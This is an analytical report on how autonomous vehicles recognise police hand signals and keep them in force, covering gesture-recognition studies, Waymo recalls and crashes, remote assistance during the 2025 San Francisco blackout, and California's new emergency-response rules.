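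Position alone gave an accuracy of 83%, movement alone gave 67%, and the two together gave 87%. But the combined accuracy for "stop" was only 71%. A raised hand can mean "stop" or "hello", and some people wave their hand up and down to stop a car, which looks like other kinds of waving. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 54 clips, with 12 of 17 "stop" gestures classified correctly. With so few clips, the true accuracy for "stop" could be between about 44% and 90%.

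Classifying gestures on a street would be harder. Each clip shows only one person, and Mahdi and colleagues cut out the frames before and after each gesture, so the classifier did not have to detect when a gesture began. The most useful of the 76 numbers was the speed of the left hand. The researchers' explanation is that people on the right side of the road tend to signal with their left hand. A classifier that relies on left-hand speed could do worse with people on the other side.

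### Vision-language models

Vision-language models might not need a fixed list of gestures. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) tested three models small enough to run without an internet connection. One person acted out eight gestures in front of a white wall, one or two metres from the camera. The researchers cut the videos into 62 clips, each eight frames or about a quarter of a second long, and asked the models to choose among nine labels.

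| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human descriptions | 72% | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 52% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 33% | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 15% | 0.14 |

Two of the models hardly distinguished between the gestures. Qwen2 answered "stop" 56 times out of 62, and VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail", as in hailing a taxi, 53 times. A car that relied on Qwen2 would obey nearly every order to stop, but it would also stop for people who were standing still or waving it on. VideoLLaMA3 did better but confused "reverse" with "stop". In both gestures the palms face the car, and only the movement differs. The human score is low too, probably because a quarter of a second is often too short to show what someone means.

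Bossen and colleagues also filmed police directing traffic at a bicycle race with a Tesla's cameras. They released these 18 videos without labels and did not test the models on them, so the scores apply only to the acted gestures.

Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, searched 346 short dashcam videos of real streets and found only 23 in which a pedestrian gestured to the car. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o frames from these and from 46 videos without gestures, and asked whether someone was signalling to the vehicle. The model was wrong or undecided on 21 of the 23 videos with gestures and 26 of the 46 without. In 16 of the 21, the gesture was small and quick, such as a hand raised to the waist or chest, and one supposed nod was so slight that the researcher who reviewed the videos couldn't find it. An officer's signals are usually larger and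 last longer, so the model might have done better on them. The errors on the videos without gestures are more relevant to police signals. In four of these videos, the model mistook ordinary arm movements for gestures, and it often inferred a signal merely because someone was near the car or crossing in front of it.

A model can name a gesture correctly and still choose the wrong response. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) paired photographs of six hand gestures with eight written scenes, such as a road with moving traffic, a factory and a living room. Models had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses, from stopping immediately to doing nothing. GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. When it was told the gesture in words, that rose only to 56.2%. Choosing the most common answer for each scene, regardless of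 the gesture, would have scored 58.3%.

GPT-4o's errors were mostly dangerous. In 20.4% of cases it recognised the gesture but failed to act when it should have, and in 2.9% it acted needlessly. The response "verify", meaning that the evidence was insufficient, was correct a quarter of the time. Four of the five models almost never chose it, so they would have been of little use in a car that must request help when the evidence is insufficient.

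The right answers in this test are partly a matter of opinion. Kim and colleagues agreed on them with a few other academics, and no one measured how often ordinary people would choose the same answers. For example, a thumbs-up from someone in a traffic lane counts as a reason for caution, although many drivers would take it as thanks. The photographs also leave out movement, which most police signals depend on.

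The models in all three tests date from 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The results are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would go wrong now.

### What companies say their cars do

In January 2019, a Waymo minivan came to a dark traffic light in Tempe during a power cut, where a police officer was directing traffic. According to TTNews' *First Responders Work With Developers to ‘Teach’ Self-Driving Cars to Pull Over*, Waymo's video shows the minivan stopping, waiting for other cars to pass, and setting off when the officer waved it through. Waymo spokeswoman Alexis Georgeson said the fleet could distinguish police from civilians in the road and follow hand signals.

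The video is weak evidence for such a broad statement. A car that treated the dead light as a four-way stop would also have stopped, waited for the others and then gone. At the time, most of Waymo's taxis still had a safety driver who could correct mistakes. In the same article, Zachary Doerzaph of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute predicted that situations with police outside their vehicles would be among the hardest, and that the last 10% of development could take up most of the total time. He also noted that people acknowledge an officer's instructions with eye contact or a nod, which a driverless car can't do.

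More recent independent accounts are mixed. *When Stopping Fails* cites TÜV SÜD's finding that some robotaxis respond to police gestures. It also describes a research system that recognised about 97% of traffic controllers' gestures in roughly 0.6 seconds, under controlled conditions and with a fixed set of gestures. However, it mentions several cases in which driverless cars failed to respond to people in authority and drove through busy intersections.

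In its latest statement, issued with its November 2026 recall, Waymo said the update it had completed on 6 November would help its cars respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency personnel at intersections, The Straits Times reports. A spokesperson told Engadget that this recall and the one over closed freeway lanes were "standard steps" in the company's approach to safety. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the cars handle normal conditions very well but struggle with the unexpected.

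Neither the recall nor Hogan's main example shows that Waymo's cars misread hand signals. In the collision that led to the recall, the car had followed the officer's directions before something blocked its view, so it had apparently read the gesture correctly. Hogan's example is the freeway traffic break, in which the police gave the order with their vehicles. But Waymo's statements don't give the share of hand signals that its cars read correctly, and the published experiments can't provide that figure because they tested different software on mostly staged gestures.

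## Keeping an officer's instruction in force

An officer may raise a palm for only a second or two, but the order to stop lasts until the officer ends it. A car that reads the gesture correctly must also keep the order in memory. Waymo's November 2026 recall over manual traffic control followed a crash in which its software failed to keep an officer's order in memory.

### The crash of 8 May 2026

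A driverless Waymo car came to an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, which cites the recall filing, an officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped before the line. While it waited, vehicles crossing the intersection hid the officer. Once they had passed and the way ahead looked empty, the car set off, although the officer had not signalled it to go. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

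Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report from Waymo to NHTSA that probably describes the same crash. The month and circumstances match, but the public copy omits the day. According to the report, the Waymo car was heading west in Austin, Texas, at about 10 in the morning when it stopped at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. It moved off after the cross traffic cleared. A southbound car then entered the intersection at an officer's direction. The Waymo car slowed to yield, but the front corners of the two cars collided while the Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph. Both cars needed a tow, but no airbags went off and Waymo reported no injuries.

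The other driver was also obeying the police. Officers stop traffic on one street to let traffic on another move, so a car that sets off without permission is likely to meet drivers who have been told to go.

Waymo's crash report omits that an officer had ordered the car to stop and that the car had lost sight of the officer. Someone searching the federal data for disobeyed orders could easily mistake the crash for an ordinary failure to yield. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo has linked no other crash to the defect. But most disobeyed orders don't lead to a crash, so Waymo's cars may well have set off too early at other times.

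The recall, number 26E087, covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo began sending out the new software in mid-September, four months after the crash. Waymo finished on 6 November, 182 days after the crash, compared with 16 days after the utility pole crash in Phoenix. AutoSpies adds that Waymo did not file the recall sooner partly because it had been discussing manual traffic control with NHTSA.

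Waymo found that the software did not fully retain a traffic controller's instruction when something temporarily hid that person. Press accounts describe the fix only as a better response to manual commands, and don't specify how long an updated car retains an instruction or what it treats as cancelling that instruction.

### Why an order outlasts the gesture

Tracking software usually deletes an object that the sensors have missed for long enough. This is reasonable for a plastic bag, which may have blown away, but if the software stores "stop" as a property of the tracked officer, deleting the officer also deletes the order. Uber's software in Tempe had a related flaw, as it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. A safer design attaches the order to the car's own lane at that intersection, so the order stays in force even if the tracker loses the officer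 or treats them as a new person when they reappear.

The car can also stop following an order while the officer is in full view. An officer who has stopped traffic on one street may lower the arm, turn round and wave on traffic from another. A gesture classifier in a stopped car should then output "no gesture", because the arm is down, and that output would count as correct in the *RSC-GestureNet* tests. If the planner treats "no gesture" as permission to go, a more accurate classifier will make the car leave sooner.

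The car also needs to distinguish an officer who is hidden from one who has left, and lidar can help. Suppose the officer was last seen 15 metres away. If pulses sent in that direction now return from 8 metres, something is in the way and the officer may still be standing there. If they return from 40 metres, they have passed through the place where the officer stood, so the officer has moved. Only the second result is evidence that the hold may be over, and it is weak because the officer may have taken two steps to the side.

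### How belief in the order should fade

Suppose the car is 98% sure that an order to stop is in force when a truck hides the officer. Suppose also that holds last 30 seconds on average, and that a hold is equally likely to end in any given second, however long it has already lasted. After t seconds without any new evidence, the probability that the order still stands is

b(t) = 0.98 × e^(−t/30).

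| Time since the officer vanished | Probability that the order still stands |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 98% |
| 5 s | 83% |
| 30 s | 36% |
| 60 s | 13% |
| 137 s | 1% |

With the earlier penalties of 1 for a needless stop and 1,000 for a missed order, setting off after five seconds has an expected penalty of about 830, compared with 0.17 for waiting. If the car goes only when the probability that the order still applies drops below 1%, it has to wait 30 × ln 98, or about 137 seconds. Minimizing the expected penalty requires a stricter threshold of about 0.1%, which the car would reach after nearly three and a half minutes.

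The formula omits the evidence that traffic provides while the car waits. Cross traffic normally moves only while the officer is holding the car's own street. The vehicles that hid the officer in the May crash were therefore a sign that the order still stood, and the probability should have stayed near 98% until they had passed.

An empty intersection is weak evidence that an officer has ended a hold. Suppose an intersection looks empty 20% of the time during a hold and 60% of the time after one ends. Seeing it empty divides the odds that the hold is still in force by three, from 49 to 1 down to about 16 to 1, which lowers the probability only from 98% to 94%.

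When a truck hides an officer, a car shouldn't change its estimate of whether the officer's order stands, because it will fail to see a gesture either way. Software that treats a hidden officer as an idle one can quickly reach the wrong answer. *RSC-GestureNet* misread 8.5% of "stop" signals as "no gesture", and correctly labelled 93.9% of idle moments "no gesture". If a car wrongly applied those rates when it couldn't see the officer, each "no gesture" result would multiply the odds that the order stands by 0.085/0.939, or about 0.09. Four results would cut the probability from 98% to 0.3%, which would take about a second at that system's pace.

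### Why waiting needs an exit

The 137-second wait depends on the assumption about how long holds last. If nine holds in ten average 30 seconds but the tenth is a road closure averaging 20 minutes, the probability that the order is still in force after 137 seconds is nearly 10% instead of 1%. It falls below 1% only after about 46 minutes. No fixed timer suits both cases. A timer short enough for ordinary traffic control would send the car into some closed roads, and one long enough for closures would leave it blocking the street.

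Waiting has its own risks even when it lasts only seconds. Platform Aeronaut describes two collisions involving Waymo cars that had stopped near officers. In San Francisco in November 2024, a car stopped for a traffic control officer and stayed where it was when the light turned green. It and a pickup truck that had pulled up behind it then collided. In Los Angeles in January 2026, a car slowed at a green light for a police officer standing partly in the road, and it was stationary when it and an SUV collided. Waymo reported no injuries in the Los Angeles crash. Stopping may have been the right decision both times, but these collisions show that F isn't zero.

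The car therefore needs a way to end the hold that doesn't rely on elapsed time, and the best is a new signal. This may come from a different officer, since several often work one intersection, but the car must then check that the new officer is addressing its lane. Rolling forward a metre might bring the first officer back into view, but the officer could think the car is setting off. If no signal comes, the car can request remote assistance, preferably well before the 137 seconds are up.

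Permission to go should expire much sooner than an order to stop. Suppose an officer waves the car through a red light, and a bus hides the officer before the car has moved. If permissions also last 30 seconds on average, the probability that this one still holds will fall from 100% to below 91% in about three seconds. In the earlier example, 91% was the threshold for crossing at walking pace with the cross traffic stopped. If the car has not entered the intersection within those three seconds, it should wait for another wave.

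### When the car remembers the order but ranks it too low

A school bus driver keeps the lights flashing and the stop arm out for as long as other vehicles must stop, so a self-driving car that can see the bus needs to store little information about the order. Waymo's cars still drove on too early in 2025, because their software determined that the cars were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

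Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, 25E084, shows how two errors combined. New predictions in the August 2025 release led the software to conclude that the car was blocking a bus, but this caused violations only because the software ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. The remedy changed that ranking. It had presumably been there all along and did no harm while the software rarely reached that conclusion. Engineers who tested the new predictions only for accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

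| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on |
| 25 September | First of the 12 citations that Waymo links to the defect |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
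| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates the cars |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more incidents with school buses in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the remedy worked |

An incident in Atlanta prompted NHTSA's investigation. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left past the extended stop arm. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably occurred, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

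The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by late November and that Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, NHTSA's Tanya Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to.

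### Did the school bus remedy work?

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the school district on 5 November to assure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. These five are weak evidence against the software remedy, because Waymo began installing it that day and took until 17 November to reach every car, so some of the cars may still have been running the old software.

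The January incidents can't be explained that way. The NTSB is investigating both, along with similar ones in Austin. One involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. NHTSA's November 2026 query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles, and the public version of the filing hides the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

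The remedy may have helped even though most of the incidents that NHTSA identified came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year later. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following twelve, 60% would have come after the remedy, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by three-quarters. Because the total is hidden, outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell.

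The later incidents may also have other causes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines the behaviour under investigation more broadly than the recall does, and includes passing a bus that is only beginning to extend its stop arm. A better ranking of goals won't help a car that passes because it detects the arm too late.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo later said it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it, and schools are closed for much of the summer. NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to calculate a failure rate.

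### State machines

The simplest way to make an order last is a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state only when specified events occur. One for police orders might look like this:

| State | What the car does | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| No order | Follows lights and signs | A probable order to stop: go to "held" |
| Held | Stays stopped and watches the officer | A clear signal to go: go to "released". The officer disappears: go to "held, officer hidden" |
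| Held, officer hidden | Stays stopped and looks for any officer | An officer reappears: return to "held". Nobody reappears within a set time: ask for help |
| Released | Crosses while checking for traffic | The car has left the intersection: go to "no order". A new order to stop: go to "held" if the car can still stop safely |

With this design, the car in the May crash would not have started just because the intersection appeared clear, since that isn't on the list of events that end a hold. Engineers can also check every transition in advance, which is much harder with a neural network.

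But a state machine can prolong a momentary error. If the car mistakes a pedestrian's greeting for an order and a bus then hides the pedestrian, the car may sit at a green light until help arrives. Without memory, the same false positive would have delayed the car by a few seconds. Engineers can limit the damage by letting the car cancel a hold if later evidence shows it was a mistake, for example if the supposed officer reappears on the pavement with a shopping bag. They also have to anticipate the ways a hold can end, including some missing from the table above, such as the officer getting into a patrol car and driving away.

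### Ranking instructions

A planner that weighs its goals by adding up penalties can abandon an order when the penalty for waiting grows too large. Suppose passing a stopped school bus carries a penalty of 100, and blocking another vehicle carries a penalty of 5 per second. If the planner predicts that the bus will stay for 30 seconds, the penalty is 150 for waiting and 100 for passing, so the car passes. Raising the penalty for passing to 1,000 prevents this unless the predicted wait exceeds 200 seconds.

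A rule hierarchy avoids this by comparing plans one rule at a time. It might rank avoiding collisions first, then obeying orders to stop, not blocking other vehicles, and making progress. The planner first discards every plan that does worse than another on collisions. It then compares the remaining plans on obedience, and considers whether the car is blocking anyone only if they are still tied. However long the wait, blocking a vehicle never justifies disobeying an order to stop by passing the bus. The car can still move out of the way of a truck rolling towards it, because avoiding collisions ranks above obedience.

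Strict ranking works badly with probabilities because the chance that a hidden officer's order still stands never falls to exactly zero. A planner that always prefers the plan with the lower chance of disobedience would therefore never set off without a new signal. Engineers can treat the order as void once that chance falls below a threshold, such as 1%, but this brings back the long waits calculated above.

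The ranking also has to be right for cases its designers didn't think of. The NHTSA report on Waymo's construction-zone recall lists a ranking error as a possible cause. Another conflict arises when an ambulance is behind a car that an officer has stopped. The officer can probably see the ambulance and may be clearing a path for it, so the car should normally stay put until the officer waves it on.

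### Learned memory

A neural network can learn to carry information forward from earlier frames, so engineers don't have to list every state and event. How long it can remember depends partly on its design. *RSC-GestureNet* would lose an order given three seconds ago because its input covers only about 2.1 seconds, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo takes in only four frames from each camera. A car using either model could still obey an officer who is hidden from view if another part of the system stored the order. A recurrent network has no such fixed limit, but it keeps the order only if it has learned to do so in training.

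A network trained on ordinary driving can learn to set off whenever the intersection is empty, even if an officer has ordered the car to wait. In most recordings of a car waiting at an intersection, the driver sets off once the cross traffic clears, so the network can predict the driver's behaviour well without remembering any officer. Recordings in which the driver keeps waiting at a clear intersection because an order still stands are rare. Engineers could create more by taking recordings of drivers who waited for an officer and erasing the officer from several seconds of the video. To match the driver's behaviour, the network would then have to use earlier frames that show the officer.

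The gesture experiments in the previous section don't show how well any of these designs would work, because they test only whether a system recognises a signal, not whether the car continues to follow it. A system could have done well in them even if it discarded every instruction as soon as the gesture ended.

Testers could easily stage a direct test on a closed track. An actor in uniform stops the car, a van pulls in between them for 5, 30 or 120 seconds, and the testers record whether the car moves before anyone releases it. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1% in that setting would take 300 runs without an early start. In some runs the actor should walk away behind the van, so that no release comes and the car has to request help.

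## What the car does when it cannot tell

When a car cannot tell whether an officer's order still stands, or whether the object ahead is a bag or a block, it can slow down, stop, pull over, turn back or ask a person for help.

| Option | Suits | Can go wrong with |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Possible light debris, with nobody close behind | Deep water, which can carry away a slow car too |
| Stop in the lane | A person who may be ordering the car to stop | An ambulance that needs the lane |
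| Pull over | A failed sensor or a lost connection | A narrow ramp, or a street with no free kerb |
| Turn back | A closed road | Traffic that has closed in behind |
| Ask a person | A scene that will stay the same for a minute | Hundreds of cars asking at once |

A car may need several of these in turn. After the Phoenix police tape incident, the Waymo car had to stop, wait for support staff and back out. The harm from a needless stop, F in the earlier braking rule, also grows with time. A ten-second stop in a side street may do almost no harm, but someone could die if the car blocks an ambulance for three minutes.

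### When the stopped car is the hazard

SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state, usually a stop, that a car enters when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. A Level 4 system has to reach that state without human help. Typically the car slows, pulls over if it can, stops and switches on its hazard lights. The reasoning is that a stopped car is unlikely to hit anything.

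*When Stopping Fails* argues that stopping works only if everyone else can get around the car. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

The 2023 Cruise crash supports the paper's argument less well than some of its other cases. The paper attributes the harm to a sudden stop with a pedestrian under the car. But according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the car stopped first and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, so at least some of the harm came from moving again. The paper describes its cases as a small sample. It also doesn't count the stops that prevented collisions, so it can't show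 that cars stop too often.

The paper proposes that perception software give the planner two confidence estimates, one for what a gesture means and one for whether the person making it has authority. The planner could then use different confidence thresholds for an order to stop and an order to run a red light. The paper also recommends sending cars official digital notices of roadworks, although these are available only where local agencies publish them.

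A third proposal is for cars to follow spoken instructions, such as "pull over at the curb", after checking that they are lawful and safe. This could help an officer standing beside a stalled car get it to move. It would also give impostors another way to control the car. Researchers have mostly tested such systems in simulation or other restricted settings. Where advice isn't enough, the paper suggests more direct remote control, which depends on a fast and reliable connection.

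### How remote assistance works

Waymo's remote staff answer questions the car sends them but don't drive it. They can watch live video from the outside cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the car has detected. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that encounters an unusual arrangement of cones and sends staff a question about which lane they close. Staff can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

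The car's own software stays in control. Waymo says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that the car keeps analysing the scene while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. The car can also reject or postpone advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a similar arrangement. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

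The car can't always reject wrong advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it detects the cyclist, but when it requests help because it can't tell whether a bus is still loading, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

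Waymo says the median one-way transmission delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The Markey report criticises the longer delay and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. When a person is advising a stopped car, their thinking time matters more than the transmission delay, since Waymo says the whole exchange takes seconds on average.

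An officer's permission to go can expire within a few seconds. If a remote assistant takes ten seconds to confirm a wave, then under the earlier assumptions there is only a 72% chance that the signal still applies, so the car has to check the officer again before it moves.

A shortage of remote assistants can add far longer delays. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That could be enough if cars rarely need help, but all seven companies that Markey's office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

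A modest rise in requests can overwhelm a team. Suppose ten assistants handle one type of question and spend 30 seconds on each answer, so they can answer 20 a minute. Most cars get a prompt reply at 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's remote staff faced such a surge on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

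Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable problems for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm their requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level, and replies slowed. Some cars waited for replies at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot.

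Asking a person to confirm that a signal is dark makes sense when dark signals are rare. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day, and the car's software reports "dark" for 99% of dark signals and 0.1% of lit ones. Only about half of its "dark" reports are correct. In a district where nine signals in ten have lost power, more than 99.9% of those reports are correct, so asking a person adds almost nothing.

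The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first withheld the number as confidential. The company released it three weeks later and said some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

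The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, or about two per car.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of those crossings involved no long stop. But the failures came close together, and Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to move one car before another can leave, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

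SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive directly.

Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Each car seemed to behave as designed, but the design allowed hundreds of cars to depend on the same remote staff at once, so better management alone might not have been enough.

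Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. According to SFCTA, Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing problems.

Fewer requests could create a different risk, because a car that crosses dark signals without contacting remote staff gives them no chance to point out a police officer it has missed. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the power cut. The blackout marker should therefore raise the car's confidence that a signal is dark and make it check more carefully for people directing traffic.

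An earthquake would be harder to handle than a power outage. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle one. The December outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo says a car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. That may work for one car, but hundreds of cars might not find enough free spaces, especially if rubble blocked the streets.

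### Blocked emergency scenes

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. The ambulance had to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer at the shooting got into the car after about 30 seconds and, with Waymo's help, took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving system and move the car to a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes.

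In September, an empty Waymo car in Austin got into a standoff with a fire engine that was trying to enter a hotel driveway, and a person had to intervene, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*. *When Stopping Fails* describes a similar case in Los Angeles in 2025, when a delivery robot hesitated while crossing a Hollywood street and held up a fire engine.

By July 2026, NHTSA had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and was demanding a solution from the companies, according to Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026). EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that companies in Texas will need licences and emergency response plans.

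At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. She warned that this could delay their response to life-threatening emergencies. Waymo replied that first responders had asked to be able to move its cars, and that it didn't want this to become the usual solution.

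Waymo also defended its caution during the power cut. It had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment to avoid unsafe crossings, and it kept the service running at first so that passengers could finish their trips. Its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, admitted that the delay in communicating with the city was "unacceptable", The Voice of San Francisco reports. The checks were reasonable when answers took seconds, but they caused much more trouble once answers took minutes, much of it for people outside the cars.

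### What first responders can now do

California's new emergency-response rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must answer their emergency hotline within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on public roads. First responders standing near a car must also be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice link. In both cases, the person who answers must know what is happening around the car.

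A quick answer doesn't always get the car moved quickly. In Austin, an officer needed nearly a minute to move the car after getting inside. The California rules therefore also require companies to give first responders access to a manual override. Each company must provide instructions for approaching, immobilising and moving the car, and must update its plan every year.

Local emergency officials can also send companies an electronic exclusion zone. Cars outside the zone must not enter it. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the two-minute limit mentioned earlier is how long the company has to instruct cars to leave. A car stuck in traffic may take longer to get out.

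An exclusion zone works best around a single fire or crime scene. In the December power cut, a zone covering the whole affected area would have sent cars through more dark intersections, where they might have stopped to ask for help again. A cap on the number of cars might have helped more, because it would have limited how many could ask at once. The DMV can now impose a cap, along with limits on where, how fast and in what weather the cars may drive.

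Companies must also report what the rules call immobilisations, including how long each one lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts only if the car is in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. More than 1,500 of the 1,593 long stops in San Francisco would not have counted, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

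Another new report covers hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, and must list the type of object the car braked for. These reports could show how often cars brake for plastic bags and other harmless debris, but they are required only for vehicles with testing permits, not for robotaxis operating under a commercial deployment permit.
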